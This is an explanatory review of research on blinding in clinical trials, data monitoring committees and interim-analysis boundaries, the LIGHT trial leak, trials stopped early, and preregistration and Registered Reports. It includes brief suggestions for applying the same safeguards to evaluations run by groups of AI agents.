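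### How knowing the treatment changes a result

Patients who know they are getting a new treatment may expect to feel better and report less pain, while those who know they are getting no treatment may drop out or look for help elsewhere. The overview *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no statistical method can reliably remove these biases afterwards.

Carers may pay more attention to one group or give it extra medicine. They also make decisions that some trials count as outcomes, such as readmitting a patient to hospital. Differences in behaviour or care are called performance bias. Surgeons are especially hard to blind, but *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes a trial in which the surgeon inserted a catheter and then left a technician to deliver or withhold the radiofrequency energy.

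Outcome assessors can judge borderline cases in favour of the treatment they believe in, which is called observer bias or detection bias. Half of the 52 trials covered by *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* relied on self-report questionnaires, in which the patients themselves are the assessors. Blinding the staff who hand out these questionnaires does not blind the patients.

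Statisticians and authors usually start work after the outcomes have been recorded. If they know which group received the treatment, they can choose analyses and wording that favour it.

### Two assessors for the same patient

In some trials, two assessors judge the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The assessors made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed.

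They measured the bias with a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose each group has 100 patients, and the blinded assessor counts 40 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the controls. The odds of failure are 40/60 and 50/50, so the odds ratio is 0.67. If the unblinded assessor counts only 30 failures among the treated patients and the same 50 among the controls, the odds ratio is 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios is then 0.43/0.67, or 0.64. A value below 1 means the treatment looked better to the unblinded assessor.

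The pooled ratio in the real trials was also 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe this as a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treated groups, but only 18% fewer in the control groups.

A few lenient verdicts were enough to cause this bias. In the median trial, changing the verdict on 3% of the patients would have removed it. The two assessors typically disagreed about 22% of patients, but most of those disagreements didn't favour either group.

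*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, that measured outcomes on a rating scale, such as the severity of an illness. Unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). Blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so the exaggeration was 68%, though the interval for that percentage is 14% to 230%. By the usual conversion, 0.23 standard deviations corresponds to a ratio of odds ratios of about 0.66, almost the same as for the yes-or-no outcomes.

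Training assessors to agree would not remove this bias. The trial with the largest bias used a facial wrinkle scale that had an agreement score of 0.87 out of 1 in an earlier study. Assessors who share an expectation can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction, and so could several AI graders.

The bias doesn't always favour the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) pooled 11 trials that measured the time until an event, such as a fracture healing. It compared hazard ratios, which describe how quickly events occur in one group relative to the other. In seven trials of a new treatment against a standard control, such as a placebo, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 27% (7% to 43%). The other four trials compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the intravenous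 form. In these, unblinded assessors favoured the intravenous control, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), presumably because they trusted it more. Across all 11 trials the ratio was 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), which on its own would suggest little bias.

The two assessors often differed in more than what they knew, so blinding may not explain the whole gap between them. In some trials, the treating doctor examined the patient in person while the blinded assessor looked at photographs. The gap was 0.30 standard deviations in the ten rating-scale trials where the assessors' procedures differed, and 0.09, with an interval that included zero, in the six where the procedures were the same. Hróbjartsson and colleagues saw no clear sign that such differences explained their result, but the subgroups are too small to rule that out.

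The average exaggeration is also smaller when more trials are included. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined three reviews of this kind, covering 83 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), an exaggeration of 14% instead of 36%. One of the three reviews covered cancer trials in which both local investigators and blinded central reviewers judged whether patients responded to treatment.

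An operator can run a cleaner version of this experiment with AI agents by giving two fresh copies of the same grader the same piece of work and telling only one of them who produced it. The copies then differ only in the information they have.

Hiding the treatment from assessors also costs little compared with running a trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study in which researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures so that surgeons couldn't see which implant the patient had. The surgeons' ratings remained just as reliable. But another study they cite found that 90% of orthopaedic trauma trials had not blinded their assessors.

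### Patients who know their treatment

A patient can't both know and not know their treatment, so the equivalent test for patients is to assign them at random to a blinded or an unblinded part of the same trial. In *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014) found 12 such trials, all of complementary or alternative medicine, with 3,869 patients in total. Patients who knew their treatment reported a benefit 0.56 standard deviations (0.41 to 0.71) larger than blinded patients did.

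In ten of the 12 trials behind this large figure, researchers compared real acupuncture, sham acupuncture and no acupuncture, and told patients that the first two were both real treatments. The unblinded effect is real acupuncture minus none, and the blinded effect is real minus sham. Subtracting the blinded effect from the unblinded one cancels out the real acupuncture and leaves sham minus none. The figure therefore includes any relief that patients actually got from the sham treatment, as well as any tendency to report what the researchers hoped to hear.

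The other two trials, of distant healing and echinacea, had four groups, so they could compare the treatment with a control under both conditions. Their average difference was only 0.17 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.41). The acupuncture trials all shared a different design, so nobody can tell whether the treatment or the design accounts for the gap.

Control patients who knew they were untreated were also 1.79 times as likely to drop out as those who didn't know (1.18 to 2.70). They may have used more additional treatments too, with a ratio of 1.55 (0.99 to 2.43). The two trials where observers also recorded outcomes showed no sign of exaggeration. An AI analyst has no symptoms to report, so this evidence is less relevant to groups of agents than the evidence on assessors.

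### Comparing whole trials

Few trials include both blinded and unblinded conditions, so most researchers compare blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, used 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis pooled trials that addressed the same question. The researchers compared the blinded and unblinded trials within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences. They analysed the blinding of patients, carers and assessors separately, and emailed some trial authors when a publication didn't make clear who had been blinded.

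Pitre and colleagues brought together 47 studies of blinding, including MetaBLIND. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) examined 540 trials of dental and other oral treatments. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined side effects instead of benefits. Xu and colleagues started with 10,069 trials but compared only those with the same drug form, dose and type of control, which left 82 trials for studying the effect of blinding patients.

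The table gives the average difference between unblinded and blinded trials, with 95% intervals. The oral-health figures are in standard deviations, where a positive number means a larger benefit in unblinded trials. The other figures are ratios of odds ratios, where a number below 1 means more apparent benefit in unblinded trials or, in the last column, less apparent harm.

| Who was not blinded | Moustgaard and colleagues | Pitre and colleagues, yes-or-no outcomes | Saltaji and colleagues, oral health | Xu and colleagues, harms |
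|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.23) | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88) |
| Carers | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) | 0.92 (0.79 to 1.07) | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.09) | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.87) |
| Assessors | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.18) | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

MetaBLIND found no average difference for any of the three groups. Even for the most subjective of the outcomes that assessors judged, where bias should be greatest, the ratio was 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63), which is in the opposite direction from the one bias would produce. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised, but they still recommend blinding where feasible, at least until someone replicates the study.

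Pitre and colleagues found that treatment effects were modestly exaggerated when patients or assessors were unblinded, but rated the certainty of these between-trial estimates as low. Few of the underlying studies adjusted for allocation concealment, which means hiding upcoming treatment assignments from the people recruiting patients. The only adjusted estimate for assessors, 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22), appears to come from MetaBLIND.

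In oral health, the difference was largest for trials that blinded neither patients nor assessors, which reported benefits 0.19 standard deviations larger (0.06 to 0.32). A lack of assessor blinding alone made no clear difference (see table).

The study of harms suggests that unblinded trials can make drugs look safer than they are. MetaBLIND found a difference in the same direction in a smaller comparison of harms in trials with and without double blinding, with a ratio of 0.64 (0.38 to 1.04). However, Xu and colleagues found nearly the same ratio for objective harms (0.69) as for subjective ones (0.66). If patients' reluctance to report side effects were the cause, objective harms should have been less affected. The unblinded trials were also older, with 73% published between 2001 and 2010, compared with 43% of the blinded ones. Some of the difference may therefore have causes other than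 blinding.

### Why the two kinds of comparison disagree

Trials with two assessors can show that knowing the treatment changes how people judge a particular case, but they are too rare to show how large the bias is across medicine. Comparisons between trials cover far more of medicine but can't isolate blinding as the cause of a difference.

One reason is confounding, since blinded trials differ from unblinded ones in other ways. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. Weaker methods in the unblinded trials would normally make a lack of blinding look worse than it is, so they don't easily explain a finding of no difference. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions, with a wide range of patients and little control over whether they follow the treatment, may be less likely to use blinding and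 may also find smaller benefits. This could cancel out the exaggeration caused by a lack of blinding.

Selection could have a similar effect. MetaBLIND can only use meta-analyses that include trials both with and without blinding, so it excludes those where researchers considered blinding so important that every trial used it.

The type of outcome matters too. The reviews of paired assessors included no clearly objective outcomes, such as death from any cause. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) pooled four between-trial studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes and found a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) for unblinded assessors. But the type of outcome can't fully explain the disagreement, because MetaBLIND's main comparison of assessors used only subjective outcomes.

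Some trials may also have been misclassified. MetaBLIND classified patients, carers and assessors as blinded in any placebo-controlled drug trial described as double blind, unless the publication said otherwise. If some of these people knew which treatment was given, the blinded and unblinded groups of trials differed less in blinding than the classification implies, which would push the ratio towards 1.

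Low statistical power explains part of the disagreement. MetaBLIND's interval for patients, 0.61 to 1.34, is compatible with a large exaggeration or with none. It excludes the average result from the ten acupuncture trials (0.63 standard deviations, or a ratio of about 0.32) but includes the result from the two other trials (a ratio of about 0.73).

For assessors, an exaggeration of about 10% falls within the intervals from MetaBLIND, the 2012 review and the 83 trials with paired judgements, although MetaBLIND's interval excludes the 2012 review's estimate of 36%. An average bias of roughly 10% seems to me the most plausible for subjective outcomes.

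An average can still hide large biases in individual trials, as the eye-infection trials show. MetaBLIND tried to measure how much the bias varied but had too little data.

### Testing whether blinding worked

Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking patients or assessors to guess the treatment. If it did, and the two groups are the same size, about half the guesses should be right by chance. In *Blinded trials taken to the test* (2007), Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported such a test.

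The answers are also hard to interpret, because people may guess the treatment from the outcome. Suppose 60% of patients improve on a drug and 40% improve on a placebo. If everyone who improves guesses drug and everyone else guesses placebo, 60% of the guesses will be right, even though nobody broke the blinding. Asking before the outcome is apparent avoids this problem but misses any unblinding that happens later. The 2010 revision of the CONSORT guideline dropped its earlier request that trials report how well blinding had worked.

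There is little direct evidence on how much failed blinding matters. In the review of rating scales, the gap between blinded and unblinded assessors was 0.19 standard deviations in 11 trials where the blinding was probably effective, and 0.28 in five where it might not have been. If failed blinding made the two assessors more alike, the gap should have been smaller in those five trials, but the intervals around both estimates are too wide to support a conclusion.

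### Agreeing on the conclusions before naming the groups

Authors who know which treatment did better can still frame the results to favour the conclusion they want. *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias* (Järvinen et al., 2014) proposes a remedy. A statistician gives a trial's authors the main results with the groups labelled only A and B. The authors write one interpretation that assumes A received the experimental treatment and another that assumes B did. After they agree to make no further changes and sign the document, someone reveals which group is which, and the authors finish the paper with the interpretation that applies.

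Writing both versions makes it harder to apply a double standard. In the tutoring example, suppose group A scored one mark higher, with a p-value of 0.20. The author must interpret this result twice, once as if A was tutored and once as if B was. If the author called the gap a promising trend in the first version and inconclusive in the second, anyone who read both would see the bias.

Järvinen and colleagues used the method in a Finnish trial that compared knee surgery for a torn meniscus with sham surgery, and found it practical and useful. The SafeBoosC III plan to write two abstracts follows the same idea. These examples show that research teams can carry out the method, but not that it makes their conclusions more accurate. Pitre and colleagues looked for studies on blinding manuscript writers and found none with results. They found one study with data on blinding statisticians, which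 suggested no effect, but with very low certainty.

The method also depends on the results not revealing which group is which. A distinctive side effect could identify the group that had the drug, so authors may need to interpret the main outcome before they see the table of harms. And if a statistician has already chosen a favourable analysis, both interpretations will be based on it.

In a direct test, some authors would receive results with the groups named and others would receive results with the groups coded. Independent readers would then judge whether the conclusions fit the data. With human authors, this would take many trials or many writing teams. AI writers would make it much easier, since separate copies could write up the same results under each condition.

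## Who may see interim results in clinical trials

A clinical trial can run for years. If the treatment is harming patients, someone should find out before the end, but the people running the trial may start to run it differently if they can follow the results. Many trials therefore give their interim results, those computed while the study is still running, to a small outside committee and almost nobody else. This is usually true even when a trial doesn't blind anyone. Doctors may know what their own patients are taking, but only the committee sees how the groups compare across all hospitals.

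### How a monitoring committee works

The sponsor, the company or public body responsible for the trial, appoints a data monitoring committee. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of University of Washington course slides, describes the usual committee as three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. In its 2006 guidance on these committees, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises sponsors to leave out the trial's own investigators and anyone with a serious financial interest in the outcome. People with strong views about the treatment may not be suitable either.

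Before anyone analyses interim data, a written charter and a statistical plan set when the committee will look and how strong a result would justify stopping. At each look, an independent statistician prepares a report in two parts. The sponsor can read the open part, which covers matters such as recruitment and dropout for all patients together. Only the committee and the statistician see the closed part, which compares the treatment groups. The committee then recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. A recommendation to continue may be only a sentence long. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always follows the recommendation.

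Investigators who knew of an early trend might recruit different patients or watch them more closely. Less obviously, not knowing the interim results leaves the sponsor free to change its plans. Suppose another company's trial suggests that strokes are a better outcome to measure than heart attacks. A sponsor that hasn't seen its own interim results can switch outcomes in good faith, but if it had seen them, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was choosing the outcome on which its drug was ahead.

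The committee gives up that freedom because it sees the data. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of the earlier guidance, advises that the committee have no role in redesigning the trial after seeing the comparison. The committee can still recommend changes that the plan specified in advance, or changes to protect patients.

### Stricter thresholds for repeated looks

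Suppose the school authority tests tutoring over five terms, with 400 new pupils each term, and a committee compares the marks after each term. If tutoring has no effect and the committee uses a significance threshold of 0.05 each time, the chance of at least one false positive is 14.2%. This is lower than the 22.6% for five tests on separate groups of pupils because each comparison includes all the earlier pupils, so successive results tend to agree. According to the SISCER slides, the rate reaches 19% with ten comparisons and 25% with twenty, and a committee that continued indefinitely would be certain to get a false positive eventually.

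The O'Brien-Fleming boundary, published in 1979, brings the total back to 5% by demanding very strong evidence at first and less later on. It applies to the z-score, which is the gap between the groups divided by its standard error. A single test at the 0.05 level needs a z-score of 1.96. With equally spaced looks, the threshold at look number i is

a / √i,

where a is the number that makes the chance of ever crossing the boundary 5% when there is no effect. For five looks, a is 4.562. The table shows the resulting thresholds for the tutoring trial, assuming that the standard error of the gap is one mark once all 2,000 pupils are in.

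| Look | Pupils so far | z-score needed | Two-sided p-value needed | Gap needed, in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 800 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 2.0 |

The boundary more than doubles the gap needed to stop the trial after the first term, which would otherwise be 4.4 marks. It also limits what the sponsor can infer from a recommendation to continue. After the first term, the sponsor would learn only that tutoring hasn't raised marks by ten or more, a gain it presumably never expected. It could infer more from the same recommendation by the fourth term.

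These early looks add little to the sample a trial needs, because the final threshold is only slightly above 1.96. A teaching page from the University of Athens puts the increase at under 3% for a five-look design. Pocock's boundary instead uses the same threshold, a z-score of 2.41, at every look, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the end. The Haybittle-Peto boundary requires a p-value of about 0.001 or lower at every interim look, then almost the ordinary threshold at the final one. A trial could therefore fall short at the fourth look with a z-score of 3.0 and succeed at the fifth with 2.0.

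Interim analyses rarely fall at even intervals. Many trials use an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% false-positive risk the committee may have used by the time a given share of the data is in. The version modelled on O'Brien-Fleming allows about 0.3% by the halfway point. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, explain that a committee using such a function can look at 53% of the data instead of 50% and adjust the threshold to match. The timing of the analysis still mustn't depend on the results.

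Committees treat these boundaries as guides. Under the 2006 guidance, a committee may let a trial continue after it crosses the boundary for benefit, for example because side effects are starting to appear. If the committee stops the trial for benefit before the boundary is crossed, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Stopping for futility, when the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues, can't create a false positive because the trial then makes no positive claim, but it can miss a real effect. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of intensive glucose control after strokes that stopped for futility at its fourth interim analysis, with 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. Outcomes were favourable for 20.5% of patients under intensive control and 21.6% under standard care.

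### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested whether naltrexone-bupropion, a weight-loss drug made by Orexigen, caused heart attacks, strokes or deaths from cardiovascular disease. The main account is *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Overweight and Obese Patients* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016). The researchers randomly assigned 8,910 patients to the drug or a placebo and planned to continue until 378 had had such an event.

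The FDA required the trial to rule out a doubling of the risk after about a quarter of the events, before the drug could go on sale, and to rule out a 40% increase by the end. The design therefore allowed a core team at Orexigen to see the first interim results, which would usually be kept secret, so that it could apply for approval. Everyone involved in the continuing trial would remain blinded, and the FDA agreed to keep the results confidential.

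The monitoring committee released the results to Orexigen in November 2013. When the FDA approved the drug on 10 September 2014, it said that far more people had learned the results than the application required. It concluded that LIGHT could no longer be used to rule out the 40% increase, although it encouraged the company to finish the trial. In March 2015, Orexigen made the results public through a patent that claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk. The hazard ratio was 0.59, and the media reported that the drug protected the heart.

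By then the committee had data from half the planned events, and the apparent benefit had mostly disappeared. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it on 12 May 2015, and the sponsors agreed. The leaders also released some of the newer results to correct the impression the patent had created. The table's event counts for each period are the differences between successive totals.

| Period | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio for all data so far |
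|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% of planned events | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| From 25% to 50% | 55 | 43 | 0.88 |
| From 50% to the end, at 64% | 29 | 22 | 0.95 |

After the first quarter, patients on the drug had 84 events and those on placebo had 65. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so it doesn't show that the drug was harmful. But it doesn't support the early benefit either.

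The first results had warning signs. Their z-score was about 2.5, but an O'Brien-Fleming boundary with four looks requires 4.05 at the first look. LIGHT had planned to test for benefit only at 50% and 75% of events. The drug group also had 5 cardiovascular deaths and the placebo group 19, but most of that difference came from patients who had stopped taking their tablets, with 1 death in the drug group and 12 in the placebo group. Since those patients were no longer taking the drug, it was unlikely to have prevented many deaths among them.

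The leak let a commercially valuable but unreliable number reach doctors and patients, and led to the end of the trial that was correcting it. It didn't make the benefit disappear, since early estimates based on 94 events are unstable whoever sees them. The final confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.38, which just excluded a 40% increase in risk. Nissen and colleagues still declined to call the drug safe by that standard, because the plan didn't allow the trial to stop early for this purpose and few patients had kept taking the drug. They estimated that a new trial would take at least three to four years.

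LIGHT shows the risk of giving interim results to a party that has its own use for them, but as a single case without a comparison, it can't show whether people who knew the results biased the later data. *CV Trial Interim Data Disclosures Need FDA Guidance, Stakeholders Say*, an article in the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet, reports a possible remedy in which the committee announces only that the trial has excluded a given level of risk. Orexigen would then have received the answer it needed for approval without seeing the hazard ratio of 0.59. In an editorial quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Sharfstein and Psaty warn that repeated breaches might force the FDA to require that safety trials be completed before it approves drugs.

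### Trials that stop early for benefit

Stopping at a properly chosen boundary limits false positives, but the estimated size of the effect can still be wrong. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for the STOPIT-2 study, explains that a trial may stop because its estimate is at a random high. The researchers compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same 63 questions. Reviewers who couldn't see the results decided which completed trials were similar enough to include.

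A 2010 study compared trials that were stopped early with completed trials on the same 63 questions. The ratio of relative risks in stopped trials to those in completed trials was 0.71 (0.65 to 0.77), so if the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk of death to 80% of the control group's, the stopped trials would typically have put it at about 57%. On 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit. The difference between stopped and completed trials was largest when the stopped trials had fewer than 500 events, and it was there whether or not a trial had used a formal stopping rule.

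Part of this gap arises because the trials that continue underestimate the effect. If the trials with the luckiest early results stop, the remaining ones have had below-average luck. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* cites Schou and Marschner, who calculated that this underestimate is roughly 10–20% for an adequately powered trial with one interim analysis at the halfway point. They also found that a meta-analysis is essentially unbiased if it includes the stopped trials.

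The tutoring example shows how both kinds of error can occur together. Suppose the true gain from tutoring is 2.8 marks, and the committee looks once, halfway through, using the O'Brien-Fleming threshold for two looks. About 21% of such trials will stop there, with an average estimated gain of 4.8 marks. The average estimate from the trials that continue will be 2.5. Averaging all the trials, weighted by number of pupils, gives the correct gain of 2.8.

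Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, argue that trials stopped early overestimate effects on average, sometimes greatly. The example supports them for a single stopped trial, which is what a doctor usually reads about first. It also supports Schou and Marschner's advice to keep such trials in a meta-analysis, because leaving them out would bias the combined estimate downwards. The ratio of 0.71 overstates the exaggeration because it compares inflated estimates with deflated ones. It may also reflect some real differences in effect, since a trial that tests a better dose is more likely to stop early.

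However, stopping early can spare patients an inferior treatment. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after a stroke, which stopped once 174 of 690 planned patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. The odds ratio in favour of the procedure was 2.24, and it was 2.28 when the researchers included all 221 patients enrolled by then, though 47 more patients could hardly have changed it much. Because the trial stopped early, 469 fewer people had to take part, about half of whom would have gone without the procedure. Readers can allow for a possible exaggeration of the benefit only if they know that a trial stopped early, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks authors to report their interim analyses and stopping guidelines.

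### Whether the committee should know which group is which

Some trials have even hidden the treatment names from the monitoring committee, labelling the results only A and B. Meinert (1998), in *Masked Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, argues that this endangers patients because a committee can't do its job without knowing which treatment is which.

Suppose there are 30 deaths in group A and 45 in group B, a difference that chance would produce about 8% of the time. If B is the placebo group, the new drug may be saving lives, but the evidence is still too weak to stop the trial. If B is the drug group, the committee might reasonably stop the trial, because it doesn't need firm proof that a new drug is killing people before withdrawing it. A committee that sees only the letters A and B has to treat both cases the same way.

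Hidden labels also make a difference between the groups harder to interpret. Before acting, a committee checks whether something other than the drug could explain the difference and whether the result fits what doctors know about the drug. Without labels, it has to do this twice, once for each group that might have received the drug. The statistician also has to remove side effects that would identify the drug from the report, or present them separately. The committee then can't weigh the drug's benefits against its harms, an objection the FDA's 2006 guidance also makes.

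Allowing the committee to ask for the labels doesn't fully solve the problem. Meinert observes that members hesitate to ask because the request suggests they are about to change the trial. Members also guess the labels and then have to talk as though they hadn't.

Meinert offers an argument but no data on how masked and informed committees perform. An informed committee could still favour the treatment it believes in, which is why the FDA tries to keep people with strong views off it. But Meinert's point that a monitoring committee needs different standards for benefit and harm is convincing. It also explains why hidden labels suit authors better than monitors, since authors should apply the same standard whichever group did better.

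The FDA recommends that data monitoring committees have access to the actual treatment assignments. A common compromise is to label the groups with codes in the printed report and send the key separately, which protects the results if someone loses the report. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance adds that committees should see how well the treatment is working as well as its side effects, because a risk that is acceptable in an effective drug may not be acceptable in an ineffective one. The 2006 guidance is still in effect. Advarra, a company that works with trial sponsors, describes the 2024 revision as not yet final in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among its additions for 2026 up to 20 October.

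### Giving interim results to a separate monitor

The committee sees interim results and can recommend stopping the trial, but it doesn't treat the patients or write the paper. An operator could divide work among AI agents the same way. A separate monitor would read the interim scores and return only "continue" or "stop", while the agents running the experiment and writing it up would see no scores until the end. If the monitor had to watch for harm, it would need to know which condition was which.

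Coding the conditions as A and B would not alone hide outcomes from the other agents. The 2024 draft counts data as unblinded whenever someone reviews them by group, even if the groups are not identified, because the size of the difference between them is still visible. The other agents would also have to be blocked from reading the monitor's files, since LIGHT's confidentiality agreement did not stop its results from spreading.

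Many AI experiments have no patients to protect, so they may not need to stop early for success. The monitor could then check only for faults and futility, leaving the whole 5% false-positive allowance for the final test. If the monitor stops a run because the score is high, the operator should expect that score to be inflated and measure it again on new data.

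## Studies of preregistration, blind analysis and masked peer review

Most research has no monitoring committee, and the people who plan a study usually analyse the data and write the paper too. Reviewers then see the results and often the authors' names. Researchers have tried to limit the influence of this information by registering a plan before the results exist, disguising the data during analysis, and hiding results or names from reviewers. Randomised trials have tested whether results and names sway reviewers. The best-known evidence on preregistration is weaker, because it compares groups of studies that also differ in other ways.

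### Heart trials before and after registration

Preregistration records what investigators plan to test, so that readers can tell whether they changed the question afterwards, but it doesn't stop investigators from seeing results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure a trial is designed to test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

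Investigators who register a trial have to name its primary outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other cardiovascular measure showed a significant benefit. If the investigators had been free to pick the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of these trials, close to the earlier rate of 57%. This is the study's best evidence that registration caused the change in the success rate, although it shows only what investigators could have done without registration.

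The study is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that it doesn't allow causal conclusions. They rule out one rival explanation, that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, because the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

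Their list of trials is another reason for caution, because 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Those trials can't have registered before they began, and registering before publication is a weaker safeguard than registering before anyone can see data.

The earlier trials on the list more often measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival, but this difference does not explain the drop in positive results. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, the number finding a benefit still fell from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

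A fall in the share of positive results does not by itself show that the results became more reliable. The share would also have fallen if the later treatments worked less well, even if every trial, early and late, had reached the right conclusion.

### Registered Reports and ordinary papers

A journal commits to publishing a Registered Report before the results exist, so it decides without seeing them. The format also fixes the researchers' plan in advance. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

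Suppose psychologists' tests detect 80% of true effects and give false positives 5% of the time. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the results would be positive, compared with the 96% in ordinary papers. If about half the hypotheses were true, about 44% would be positive. So ordinary papers can't be a fair sample of what psychologists find, unless almost all their hypotheses are true and almost all their studies are very large.

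Publication bias alone could explain why ordinary papers report positive results more often than Registered Reports, even if no one p-hacked. Suppose 100 honest studies produce 44 positive results and 56 null ones. If journals publish all the positive results and only two of the null ones, 96% of the published results will be positive. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the Registered Reports had less publication bias, fewer inflated false positives, or both, but their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

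The comparison between Registered Reports and standard papers isn't randomised, because researchers choose the format. Someone who wants to repeat a doubtful finding has good reason to prefer a Registered Report, since a null result will still be published, and doubtful findings produce more null results under any format. A randomised test would assign research teams by chance to write a plan or not, then repeat all the studies on new data to see whose conclusions held up. Running this test with teams of AI analysts would be much cheaper than with teams of people.

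### Plans that nobody checks

Preregistration protects readers only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. Suppose the analyst in the tutoring example registers a test of maths marks, finds no effect, and reports a gain in overall marks instead. The analyst can still truthfully write that the study was preregistered, and a reader who doesn't look up the plan will trust the paper more than they should.

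*Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of 2,000 psychologists in which more than half admitted to leaving some of their outcome measures out of a paper. Researchers can have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as a school closing halfway through a study, but the departure does harm if they don't report it.

Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) set out to show that good research practices work. Their paper, *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable*, reported how well 16 new experimental findings held up when four laboratories repeated the experiments. According to UC Santa Barbara, the laboratories spent six years on the project and used preregistration, large samples and faithful repetition. One team member called the result "an existence proof".

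*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. According to a blog post signed Jessica (2024), *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the journal had investigated for more than seven months after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice. According to the notice, the authors misstated what the project was designed to test and reported some results incompletely. The notice also says that they had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper said they had, and that they chose some of them "with knowledge of the data".

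The problem was in the claim about all 16 findings together, and the retraction doesn't show that any one of them is false. A group of AI agents could easily repeat the mistake if each analyst registers its own experiment but the writer can still choose how to combine the results.

The paper would have been weak evidence for preregistration even without these faults. All four laboratories used the recommended practices, so the study had no comparison group.

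### Whether plans discourage discovery

The main objection to preregistration is that the most interesting result may be one nobody planned for. Button and colleagues note that reviewing a Registered Report can delay the start of a study by several months, which rules out the format for many student projects, and that the format suits some kinds of research better than others.

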